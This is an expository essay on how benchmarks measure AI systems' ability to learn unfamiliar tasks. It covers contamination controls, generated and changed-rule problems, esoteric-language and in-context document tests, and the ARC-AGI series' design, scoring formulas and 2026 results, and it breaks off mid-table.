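A designer can collect problems as other people publish them, instead of writing new ones, and score each model only on those that appeared after its training data ends. LiveCodeBench does this for programming problems, and Sharma and Chopra describe its rolling release as ruling out leakage by construction. The evaluator needs only the model's cutoff date, not its training data. To compare two models with different cutoffs, the evaluator uses only problems published after the later cutoff.

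The dates also allow one model's scores to be compared on problems from before and after its training cutoff. A sharp drop at the cutoff suggests that the model had memorised earlier problems, but the problems may have become harder at the same time. Testing a second model with a later cutoff helps to distinguish these explanations, because harder problems would lower both models' scores in the same month, while memorisation would make each model's score drop at its own cutoff.

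Choosing problems by date protects only against the training data a developer admits to using. A later update can bring newer problems into the training set, and a "new" contest problem may reuse an old idea. There is stronger evidence that one group of models had not seen the data in *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of learning from documents in the prompt. Tencent, which helped build the benchmark, released its HY 2.0 models before the team finalised the data, so those models could not have trained on it.

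An item can be reliably dated as new and still be of a familiar kind. A programming contest held in May, for example, usually calls for the same techniques as contests from earlier years. For this reason, shash42 thinks "live" benchmarks are as easy to optimise for as fixed ones, unless the type of problem keeps changing unpredictably. He gives no measurements, but his argument follows directly from how developers train on verifiable tasks. Dates give stronger evidence when the recent material itself contains something to learn, such as the manual for a new product.

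### Problems generated by a program

A program can draw random values, build a problem from them and compute the correct answer. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses such scripts to generate arithmetic problems, 50 for each combination of two number bases, two operations and ten number lengths, or 2,000 in all. Each model attempts every problem 32 times, which gives 64,000 answers per model. A fixed random seed lets other researchers reproduce the set.

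Generating test items makes memorising them almost impossible if there are enough possibilities. There are roughly $10^{20}$ pairs of ten-digit decimal numbers. The one-digit additions in base 7 use only the numbers 1 to 6, which form 36 ordered pairs, so a set of 50 must contain repeats.

Designers can also make the items longer or more deeply nested. Sharma and Chopra cite ConvexBench (2026), which tests whether models can tell if a function composed of simpler ones is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped. The models' F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell from about 1.0 with two layers of composition to about 0.2 with a hundred. Such a fall shows that a method breaks down on large instances, but it gives little evidence of how quickly the model would learn a different kind of problem.

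As with the synthetic grid puzzles, a developer can train on the same kind of problem without seeing the test items, since a different seed yields another 2,000 problems with answers. A generator can produce new kinds of problems only if it varies the rules as well as the numbers. Even then, a developer may train on the parts the generator combines to make those rules. The ARC games' designers build their environments by hand for a similar reason, and keep some of them private.

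### Variants that measure reliability

Small variations on a task can be used to test consistency rather than the ability to handle novelty. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, launched in November 2026, consists of 544 elementary text and image prompts in 136 families of four. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes the exam's aim as measuring whether models solve simple tasks, and slight variations of them, every time. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

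Families of variants can reveal a difference between two models with the same average score. Suppose both models answer 408 of the 544 prompts correctly, or 75%. The first gets all four prompts right in 102 families and none right in the remaining 34. The second gets three of the four right in every family. An employer could trust the first model with 102 of the tasks but couldn't trust the second with any of them.

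Neither result would show how well the models learn, because the test doesn't require them to learn anything. Reading letters, naming colours and putting answers in order are familiar skills, and a model that learns quickly but is careless might do badly on the test. Google reports significant progress by frontier models over the preceding six months. That progress could have come from practice on everyday questions as easily as from better generalisation. LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), an Italian news report, also notes that the test comes from a developer and is not an independent evaluation.

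Google also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. Models can get a question wrong even when it isn't new to them, so this process selects for difficulty rather than novelty. Variants have a more limited use in a test of learning. Four versions of an unfamiliar task can show whether a system learned the rule or got one answer by luck.

### Familiar tasks with changed rules

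A designer can make a familiar task less familiar by changing a rule and leaving the rest alone. The method goes back to *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, who found that language models did consistently worse on familiar tasks when the usual assumptions changed.

Arithmetic in another base is the standard example. In base 7 the digits run from 0 to 6, so 5 + 6 is 14, meaning one seven and four ones. A system that has learned how to carry only has to carry at seven instead of ten, but one that relies on remembered decimal sums will answer 11. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* states the base-7 rule in the prompt and also gives the models corresponding decimal problems. The decimal results show whether a model can handle the operation and the answer format, so a lower score in base 7 suggests that the changed rule is the cause.

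Some items do not test whether the model has applied the new rule. Of the 36 one-digit sums, 15 are below seven and so have the same answer in base seven and base ten. A model that kept adding in base ten would therefore still score about 42%. If the digits are random, that score falls to about 24% for two-digit numbers and 0.3% for ten-digit ones. Designers can count only the items on which the two rules give different answers.

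The changed rule may also be less novel than it looks. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 alongside decimal. Programmers routinely use bases 8 and 16, so models have probably seen these far more often than bases 9 and 11. In any base, a model can convert the numbers to decimal, add them and convert the result back. This method sensibly combines known skills, but it requires less new learning than one might infer from a correct answer.

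*The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) applies the method to harder mathematics by altering rules such as the order of operations. If addition comes before multiplication, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. The study takes 500 problems from MATH, a widely used benchmark, and uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to change a rule for each one and adapt the problem to it. After an audit for unsolvable problems, 472 remain. These can still be harder than the originals, because competition problems often contain expressions that cancel neatly, and a new order of operations may leave an awkward fraction instead. A lower score would then reflect longer calculations as well as an unfamiliar rule.

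Changing a familiar rule also tests whether a model can suppress a habit. A driver who has just moved to a country where traffic keeps to the other side may understand the rule and still turn into the wrong lane. Similarly, a model may make mistakes under a changed rule because the old rule interferes, even if it could have easily learned an unfamiliar set of rules.

### Languages and rules taught in the prompt

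Invented or very rare material reduces this interference because the system has no strong habit to override. The prompt might contain the grammar book of a language with few speakers, the rules of a made-up game or the documentation of an obscure programming language. The designer must ensure that the prompt contains enough to solve the task and that the system cannot solve it without the prompt.

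Linguistics olympiads have set people problems like this for years. A puzzle gives a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver works out enough grammar to translate others. But a language obscure to a schoolchild may be familiar to a model. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) looks at the 19 puzzles for which OpenAI's o1 model gave completely correct solutions. They mostly involved well-known languages with plentiful resources, and only one came from the hardest level. The model may have translated from prior knowledge instead of working out the grammar from the examples.

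LingOly-TOO, a remake of an earlier set of olympiad puzzles, tries to remove the advantage of already knowing the language. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that experts disguise each language using rules they devise, and that the prompt refers to it only as "Language X". A model that knows the real language can no longer rely on remembering its words, but it can still work out the grammar from the examples. The general form of the puzzle is still familiar, so past puzzles could give a model practice.

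Another check is to remove information. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) deletes individual examples from olympiad puzzles and records which questions depend on them. If a model still answers a question correctly without an example that the question depends on, it is guessing or using knowledge from outside the puzzle.

#### Obscure programming languages

Tasks in obscure programming languages can be unfamiliar to a system and still be graded automatically. Sharma and Chopra's EsoLang-Bench has 80 problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to classical algorithms. A programmer can in principle solve each problem in Python, JavaScript or any of five "esoteric" languages, which their inventors made strange on purpose. Brainfuck has eight commands that operate on a tape of memory cells. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look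 like dialogue from a play. Befunge-98 places instructions on a two-dimensional grid, and Unlambda builds everything from a few abstract functions.

Public code in these languages is scarce. Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 Python repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. The languages also have almost no commercial value, so AI developers have little reason to train on them, although a benchmark that uses them could give developers a reason if it became popular.

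The prompt included full documentation of the language, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests. The best of the five models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model exceeded 11.2% under any of five prompting methods. Adding three solved examples raised the average score by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. By the measures of the previous section, the models learned almost nothing from the examples beyond what they had learned from the documentation.

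In a follow-up published within months, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* (June 2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the problems in four of the languages to coding agents, models that can write files and run programs as they work. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the results for six agents. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, though it had reached at most 11.2% in any language in the original study. Kimi K2.5, another of the original models, solved 11.3%. The low scores in the original study therefore did not show a fixed limit on what GPT-5.4 could do with an unfamiliar language.

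The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate code in the strange languages, rather than writing it directly. They ran the generated code locally and corrected the Python until it worked. Another post by Vaughan (2026) reports that forbidding this strategy lowered scores by up to 63 percentage points. An agent still has to learn how Brainfuck behaves to write a program that generates it, but it can do much of the algorithmic work in a language it knows well. A designer should allow this strategy when testing whether a system can get a job done, but a ban makes sense when measuring how well the system can reason directly in the new language.

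Sharma and Chopra attribute the original failures largely to scarce training data, but their figures fit that explanation only loosely. Befunge-98, on which the models did best, had 86 repositories, while Whitespace, on which every model scored zero, had 125. Vaughan reports that in the follow-up, the gap between strong and weak agents came almost entirely from Befunge-98 and Brainfuck, although Brainfuck had by far the most public code of the esoteric languages. How awkward each language is to write probably matters too. All five are Turing-complete, meaning they can express any computation, but a solution may still be hard to write. Human programmers would also take longer to write a sorting program in Brainfuck than in Python.

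#### New documents in the prompt

CL-bench uses material closer to professional work. Its experts wrote 500 contexts, averaging about 10,000 tokens each, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. They invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered some, for instance by changing a scientific definition, and took some from recent and highly specialised documents. In a separate check, Dou and colleagues removed the contexts, and the model they tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7%, the best result among ten models in February 2026. The near-zero result without the contexts is good evidence that the successes came from reading them.

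The failures are harder to interpret because a model gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion, and tasks average 16.6 criteria. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 92% of the time would complete only about a quarter of the tasks. An answer can also reflect a correct reading of a fictional law and still fail because of its layout. Dou and colleagues found format errors in 35% of GPT-5.1's failures, often alongside other mistakes.

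CL-bench also tests the use of stated rules more than learning from a few examples. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 17,502 specification items for the benchmark's tasks to their sources and found that 71.6% came from explicit declarations and 2.0% from implicit examples. Models did worse, averaging 11.8%, in the category that required discovering a pattern in data or reasoning about a simulated environment.

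Dou and colleagues recommend that developers train models on synthetic documents paired with tasks that require using those documents. This could make models more useful, but it would also give them practice at tasks such as reading and applying a fictional legal system.

### Separating novelty from difficulty and confusion

A system can do worse on a new task because the task is new, because it is harder or because the instructions confused the system. Testing people on both the familiar and new versions helps a designer account for difficulty, though people will not always find the two equally hard. Adults have practised decimal arithmetic for years, for example, and will also slow down in base 7. The designer can therefore compare the drop in people's scores with the drop in the system's. If people who read the instructions fall from 98% to 90% while the system falls from 98% to 40%, greater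 difficulty alone probably does not explain the system's result.

When testing people is impractical, experts can estimate how hard tasks are. For *Think Fast*, four medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad estimated how long puzzles at each level would take. Their average estimates ranged from 8 minutes for the easiest level to 75 minutes for the hardest. Designers can use such estimates to choose old and new puzzles of similar difficulty, although experts may misjudge how long a task would take a beginner.

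Changing one feature at a time also helps. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) uses pairs of number puzzles that differ only in the base of the unknown number system. The solver sees ordinary decimal numerals in both versions, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the base more cleanly than comparing unrelated puzzles would.

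A simple question can check whether the system understood the instructions. Before setting base-7 multiplication, an examiner can ask which number comes after 36 (the answer is 40). For a new programming language, the examiner can ask what a two-line program prints. If the system answers correctly but then fails the main task, it has understood at least the basic rule but cannot yet apply it to a longer problem.

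The errors in EsoLang-Bench give similar information after testing, and they show differences that a single accuracy figure would hide. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of GPT-5.4's attempts without examples broke the rules of the language and never ran. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15–20% failed this way, while 35–60% ran but gave the wrong output. The model had learned the grammar of these two languages but could not reliably express an algorithm in them.

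Discarding every system that fails a comprehension check can distort a comparison. Understanding the instructions is part of learning a new task, so the remaining systems would make such learning look easier than it is. Reporting both the comprehension and task results avoids this.

### Counting kinds instead of items

A thousand items can measure performance on one kind of task very precisely and still say little about the next kind. Suppose a test contains $K$ kinds of task with $n$ items each. If the kinds are a random sample of those the evaluator cares about, the variance of the average score is

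$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Kn}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance in the system's success rate between kinds and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between items of the same kind. Adding items shrinks only the second term.

Suppose a system succeeds half the time on average across kinds of task, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between kinds. A test of 1,000 items of one kind estimates that average with a standard error of 30 points, and using a million items of that kind would hardly reduce the error. Spreading the 1,000 items over 50 kinds reduces it to about 4.4 points.

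*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves that measuring a model's error rate to within $\varepsilon$ on each of $m$ unrelated kinds of task takes on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ tests. The proof uses a model whose success rate on each kind is set slightly above or slightly below one half by a separate coin toss, so tests on one kind give no information about the others. If the kinds overlap enough for one mixture of items to represent them all, the number of tests required grows only with the logarithm of $m$.

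These results assume that the evaluator knows every kind of task in advance. An evaluator testing for unforeseen tasks must instead argue that the kinds in the test resemble the ones that will come up later.

Item counts can therefore overstate how much is new in a test. The 2,000 arithmetic problems cover only two operations in two bases. EsoLang-Bench poses 80 problems in each of five languages to make 400 items, but these provide only five cases of learning a new language. CL-bench's 1,899 tasks draw on 500 contexts, many of which call for similar kinds of reading. The table shows, for each method, what the designer has made new and what a system may already have practised.

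| Method | What is new | What remains familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh version of a known test, such as GSM1k | The individual items | The kind of problem, its format and the methods that solve it |
| Problems dated after training, such as LiveCodeBench | Items published after the cutoff | Usually the kind of problem and the standard techniques |
| Problems from a generator | The values, and sometimes the length or depth | The rules built into the generator |
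| Controlled variants, such as Humanity's First Exam | Small details of each prompt | The task and the skills it needs |
| Familiar tasks with changed rules | One stated rule | The rest of the task, and often a way to convert back to the old rule |
| Disguised olympiad puzzles, such as LingOly-TOO | The visible form of the language | The puzzle format and general patterns of grammar |
| Obscure programming languages, such as EsoLang-Bench | Most of the notation and how programs run | The algorithms, and Python if the system may use it |
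| New documents in the prompt, such as CL-bench | Facts, rules and procedures | Reading, reasoning and applying written instructions |

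## The ARC-AGI benchmarks: from design to score

The ARC-AGI series is one attempt to put these ideas into practice. François Chollet released the first set of puzzles in 2019 alongside his theory of skill acquisition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later founded with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each new version changed what a system has to learn, and the third also changed how the designers keep developers from preparing for the test.

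### Coloured grids with a hidden rule

ARC-AGI-1 is the original set of "before" and "after" grid puzzles. Each puzzle usually has two to six example pairs, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and typical rules include completing a pattern or dropping objects as if by gravity.

Suppose the first "before" grid contains three blue shapes of two, five and nine cells, and its "after" grid contains only the nine-cell shape. The rule could be "keep the largest shape". If that shape is also the leftmost, the rule could equally be "keep the leftmost shape", and the solver needs a second pair, with the largest shape on the right, to tell which is correct. This requires no schooling, only the ability to recognize objects and compare their sizes.

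The designers expected two features to block shortcuts. Every task has its own rule, so remembered answers are useless, and a handful of examples is too few for methods that need thousands. This worked for several years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Under Chollet's developer-aware standard, the programmers get credit for some of that 20%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that by early 2024 developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best score was still around 34%.

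Scores then rose quickly. In the 2024 competition, several teams used test-time training, which means updating a model's weights on the examples that come with each test task. The ARChitects won with 53.5%, while MindsAI reached 55.5% but did not publish its system. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored nearly 76% in December 2024 with a modest amount of computation. With 1,024 attempts per task, o3 scored 88%, above the 85% that the organisers used as a human baseline. Chollet concluded that the benchmark was becoming saturated, citing both o3 and much cheaper systems, some of them relying on brute force, that could reach 81%.

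### Longer chains of rules

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid format of ARC-AGI-1 but uses more complex rules. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out that a small shape represents an instruction for another part of the grid. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that language models without a reasoning stage scored 0% and the available reasoning systems scored in single digits, while at least two people had solved each task. The ARChitects' system scored 3%, down from 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder.

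That fall of 50 points is hard to attribute to novelty alone. The foundation described the new tasks as about as easy for people as the old ones, but by its own figures people took roughly 300 seconds on average to solve them, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. A system that sometimes makes a mistake in a step will fail far more often on a long task, even if each step is familiar.

NVARC won the 2025 competition with a score of 24%, at a cost of about 20 cents per task. Commercial models, which are not bound by the competition's computing limits, scored much higher. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both grid benchmarks by mid-2026, and that the two score charts had come to look the same.

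The way the designers divided the tasks may have made preparation easier. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* lists 1,000 public training tasks and three sets of 120 (one public, one semi-private and one private) that the designers drew from the same distribution. This makes scores on the three sets comparable, but it also lets anyone who can generate tasks like the public ones generate tasks like the hidden ones. The foundation came to suspect that models had been trained on such generated tasks.

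### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though not every game uses all of these. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

In a public game labelled cd82, one key rotates a container and another pours paint. A level ends when the player reproduces a small target picture shown in the corner. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 played it. The model had identified the key that rotated the container by its fourth move and the one that poured paint by its sixth. But it never combined these facts to work out that it should line up the container and then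 dip it to copy the picture.

A grid puzzle provides all its evidence at the start, but in a game the player has to decide what evidence to collect, and every experiment uses up a move. *ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games are meant to exercise: exploring, building a model of how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it. The score does not measure them separately, so a player that understands the mechanics perfectly but picks the wrong goal gets zero for the level, as does one that understands nothing.

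### Building games that nobody has practised

The foundation set up an in-house studio to produce the games. Developers could assume that players understood objects, basic geometry, simple physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some things act with a purpose. They could not use letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys or flowers, or conventions such as green for "go". The studio keeps the games' informal names private because a name might hint at the goal.

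Each game has at least six levels. The first is a deliberately easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what earlier ones taught. Making a single mechanic bigger or faster does not count as making a level harder. A player that learns something on level 2 should therefore need it again on level 5, so later levels test whether the player remembers what it learned.

#### The novelty test

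Every game has to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. To check for overlap, the designers asked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs joined together. If so, they regarded the games as probably too similar. Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ be the lengths of the separate programs and $\ell_{12}$ the length of the joint one. The test flags a pair when

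$$\ell_{12} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(\ell_1 + \ell_2)$$

The idea comes from Chollet's theory, which measures how much a solver still has to learn by the length of the extra program it needs. But 50% is a very lenient threshold. A program that solves both games also solves each one, so if all three programs are as short as possible, $\ell_{12}$ is at least as large as both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, and therefore at least their average. The test can then flag a pair only if the two games need equally long programs and a single program of that length solves both.

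Real programs contain some unnecessary code, so in practice the test may catch slightly more overlap. Even so, two games would pass if their solutions took 400 lines each and shared 300 of them. The separate programs total 800 lines, while a joint program needs 500 (the 300 shared lines plus 100 for each game), which is 37.5% shorter. A player who had mastered one game would already have three quarters of the solution to the other. The test removes only near-duplicates, so the designers have to judge lesser overlaps themselves.

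#### Random play

The studio also had to make sure that nobody could win by luck. Its software plays each game at random for up to 50,000 moves to confirm that no level is beaten by chance. It then plays a million random moves, during which every level after the tutorial must stay unbeaten, and another million to find crashes and other defects. The studio wrote its own game engine to run at 1,000 frames per second or more, and at that speed a million moves take about 17 minutes.

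A separate program maps the game as a network, with a node for every distinct state and a link for every possible move. It can then calculate the chance that a random player wins a level, or put bounds on that chance when the network is too large to explore fully. The designers accept a level if the chance is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The chance for the opening level of the game ls20 is higher, at exactly 1 in 355, but the designers tolerate lucky wins on tutorials.

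These checks exclude blind luck, but a system can still pass them by searching systematically with little understanding of the game. In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, the best entry on three hidden games was StochasticGoose, from the research group Tufa Labs. It used a small neural network to predict which moves would change the screen, so it wasted fewer moves on ones that did nothing. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. The runner-up, Blind Squirrel, built a map of the states it had seen and scored 6.71%. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both as exploring as much of the game as possible so that they might hit on a winning combination. The main defence against this kind of search is a scoring rule that penalises wasted moves.

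#### The split into public and private games

The foundation published 25 of the 135 games and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet. The companies' servers receive these games during the test, so there is a small risk of leakage. The foundation reserves the other 55, the fully private set, for its competition and shares them with very few partners.

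This reverses the balance in ARC-AGI-2, where public tasks far outnumbered hidden ones. The hidden games are also harder than the public ones and deliberately different, with few shared mechanics. Developers can learn the controls and screen format from the public games, but practice on those games' rules should help much less.

The drawback is that the public games no longer predict a system's official score. ARC Prize reports that one of the 2026 prize winners said results on them were not a reliable guide to his place on the leaderboard. This is to be expected if the split works as intended, though small samples of games would also make such results unreliable. Outsiders therefore cannot inspect the games on which the important comparisons are based.

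### From moves to a score

The score compares a system's moves with those of people playing the same game for the first time. Let $a$ be the number of actions the system takes on a level and $h$ the human baseline, which is the number taken by the median person among those who completed the level. (With an even number of finishers, the baseline comes from the slower of the two in the middle.) *ARC-AGI-3* defines the level score as

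$$s = \left(\min\left\{\frac{h}{a},\ 1.15\right\}\right)^2$$

A level that the system does not complete scores zero. Later levels weigh more, because each level's weight is its number, so in a five-level game the last level counts five times as much as the tutorial. The weights of the first $k$ levels add up to $k(k+1)/2$. If the system completes those $k$ levels out of $n$, with a score of $s_l$ on level $l$, its score for the game is

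$$E = \min\left\{\frac{k(k+1)}{n(n+1)},\ \frac{2}{n(n+1)}\,\big(s_1 + 2s_2 + \dots + k\,s_k\big)\right\}$$

The left term is a cap that stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The benchmark score is the plain average of $E$ over all games.

Take an agent that completes three of five levels, in 10, 24 and 40 actions, where the human baselines are 10, 12 and 20.

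| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Ratio | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | – | not completed | – | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | – | not completed | – | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the game score is 2.25/15, or 15%. The cap is (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, and has no effect here. Without squaring, the score would be (1 + 1 + 1.5)/15, or about 23%. The designers square the ratio because they think half credit is too generous for taking twice as many moves as a person. For ten times as many moves, squaring cuts the credit from 10% to 1%.

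The formula's five levels are a simplification. The design calls for at least six, and the public games have six to ten. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the same three results would give 10.7%.

To save money, the foundation also stops an agent that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. Finishing the level after that point would have earned the agent a level score of less than 4%. The agent also cannot attempt the later levels, but one that inefficient on an early level would seldom have gained much from them.

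#### What changed in April 2026

The formulas above come from an April 2026 revision. At the March launch, the baseline was the second-best human player, and a level score could not exceed 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. The first is that in at least one level, players had to guess at an early choice that determined whether the shortest route stayed open, so one fast player's lucky guess could set the standard for everyone. The second is that a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one still finished below 100%.

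Suppose five people complete a level in 8, 10, 14, 20 and 30 actions. The March baseline is 10 actions and the April baseline is 14. An agent that takes 28 actions would score 13% under the March rules and 25% under the April revision.

ARC Prize put the net effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems. In March, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. In the April paper, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%, followed by Gemini with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. The new rules can only raise the score of a given run, so something else must also have changed to lower GPT-5.4's score, perhaps the runs or the games. The order of the models means very little when their scores are this close to zero.

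#### How high can a level score go?

The paper's text and formula give different values for the new cap on level scores. In the text, the maximum is 115%. The formula limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows scores of up to 132%. The announcement matches the text, with the cap rising from 100% to 115%. The foundation's list of software changes, published under the name ARC Prize, gives the new cap as "1.15x human baseline", which could mean either.

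The difference is irrelevant for a model that scores 0.5%, but it can be large for one that plays better than people. For example, an agent might need half the baseline number of actions on the first four of five levels and twice the baseline on the last. It would score 75% under the March cap, 85% under a cap of 115%, and 96.5% under the formula as printed.

Either reading also weakens the announcement's claim that an AI scoring 100% has matched the median person on every level of every game, because extra credit on some levels can now offset a shortfall on others. With a cap of 115%, an agent that reaches the cap on the first four levels can take about 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100% for the game.

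### The scores so far

The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores took about six months. The table lists results on the semi-private games under ARC Prize's standard conditions, including those of models that did not set a record.

| Model | Developer | When | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Mid-2026 | 1.5% |
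| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Mid-2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | 62.7% |

If all 55 semi-private games had six levels, a model could score 0.5% by completing the tutorial in six of them at human speed and nothing else. The models of March 2026 therefore made very little progress in the games. A score of 62.7% is harder to interpret because it is an average that very different results can produce. An agent would score about that much if it completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched people in 63% of the games and completed nothing in the rest.

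Two of the models in the table have scored higher under other conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with settings that let the model keep its earlier reasoning and summarise old material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the result as 38.3%. That is nearly five times the model's 7.8% in the table, but OpenAI says the score tripled, so it must have measured the improvement from a different starting point. It is therefore unsafe to compare the 38.3% directly with Opus 5's 30.2%.

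The ARC Prize foundation itself tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. (A harness is the software that handles a model's prompts, memory and actions during a test.) ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (late October 2026).

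ARC Prize adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. According to R&D World, this figure comes from a run with the second harness and covers only the levels Astra completed, on which it averaged 51.7% fewer moves. It does not measure how efficiently Astra played in the run that scored 62.7%.

### The 2026 competitions

The foundation's competitions and its leaderboard test different things. Competition entrants submit complete systems that run within a fixed computing budget, and they must publish their methods to win money. The ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page lists the budget for the grid competitions as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. By contrast, a run of Astra on the 55 semi-private games cost about $26,000.

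The 2026 competition offers $2 million in prizes across an ARC-AGI-2 track, an ARC-AGI-3 track and an award for papers. The first eligible agent to score 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 track wins $700,000, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. The ARC-AGI-2 track is running for the last time, and ARC Prize has promised that track's grand prize to the best team, whatever its score. Submissions closed on 2 November 2026, and ARC Prize scheduled the results for 4 December.

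The three winners of an interim ARC-AGI-3 prize at the end of June all used open models small enough to run locally. Tufa Labs came first with "The Duck", in which a 27-billion-parameter model writes and runs short Python programs to examine the screen before choosing a move. Tufa Labs found that hand-built tools made the model play worse, and that the gains came from better underlying models and from letting the model see the board as an image. The two runners-up showed a model pictures of the recent screens and had it return its next moves in a fixed format. One of them had also written code to generate several candidate moves and choose among them, but his best run used none of it.

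Progress on the ARC-AGI-2 track was modest compared with that of commercial models. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger combined NVARC's system from the year before with their own program, which contains no neural network, and reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on the same benchmark. Some of that gap must come from differences in model size and budget, so it is hard to interpret as a difference in learning ability.

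A fourth version seems likely. *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (TBPN Digest, March 2026) summarises an interview in which Knoop spoke of annual releases up to a fifth version, and Case and Danger say ARC-AGI-4 will be about open-ended innovation. An automatic check for innovation would be much harder to write than a check that a level has been finished.

### What an action count leaves out

The forum post *momom2's Shortform* calls the contrast between ARC-AGI-3 scores of 100% for people and under 1% for AI close to "p-hacking", or adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. It argues that the designers defined the human level as 100%, penalized slower performance and hid faster performance, which made the score nearly all-or-nothing.

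This objection is fair for the weak models of early 2026. Opus 4.7 discovered what the keys in cd82 did but earned almost no credit for it. The objection is much weaker in the middle of the range, where an agent that takes 26% more actions than a person scores 63% and one that takes twice as many scores 25%. It applies again at the top, where an agent that needs half as many moves as the median person and one that needs a tenth as many both score 100%. The benchmark cannot measure further improvement, so the foundation has to report the raw action counts separately, as it did for Astra.

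#### Thinking between moves

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* states that reasoning steps and calls to other software do not count as actions. The designers treat moves as the one resource that people and machines use in the same units, which is sensible for some purposes. When each experiment is slow or dangerous, as in a laboratory, it is worthwhile for an agent to think for an hour if that avoids one experiment.

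Astra's results illustrate how much this matters. The foundation ran the model at several levels of reasoning effort. The results below are for four of those levels, with the Standard harness.

| Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the run in dollars |
|---|---|---|
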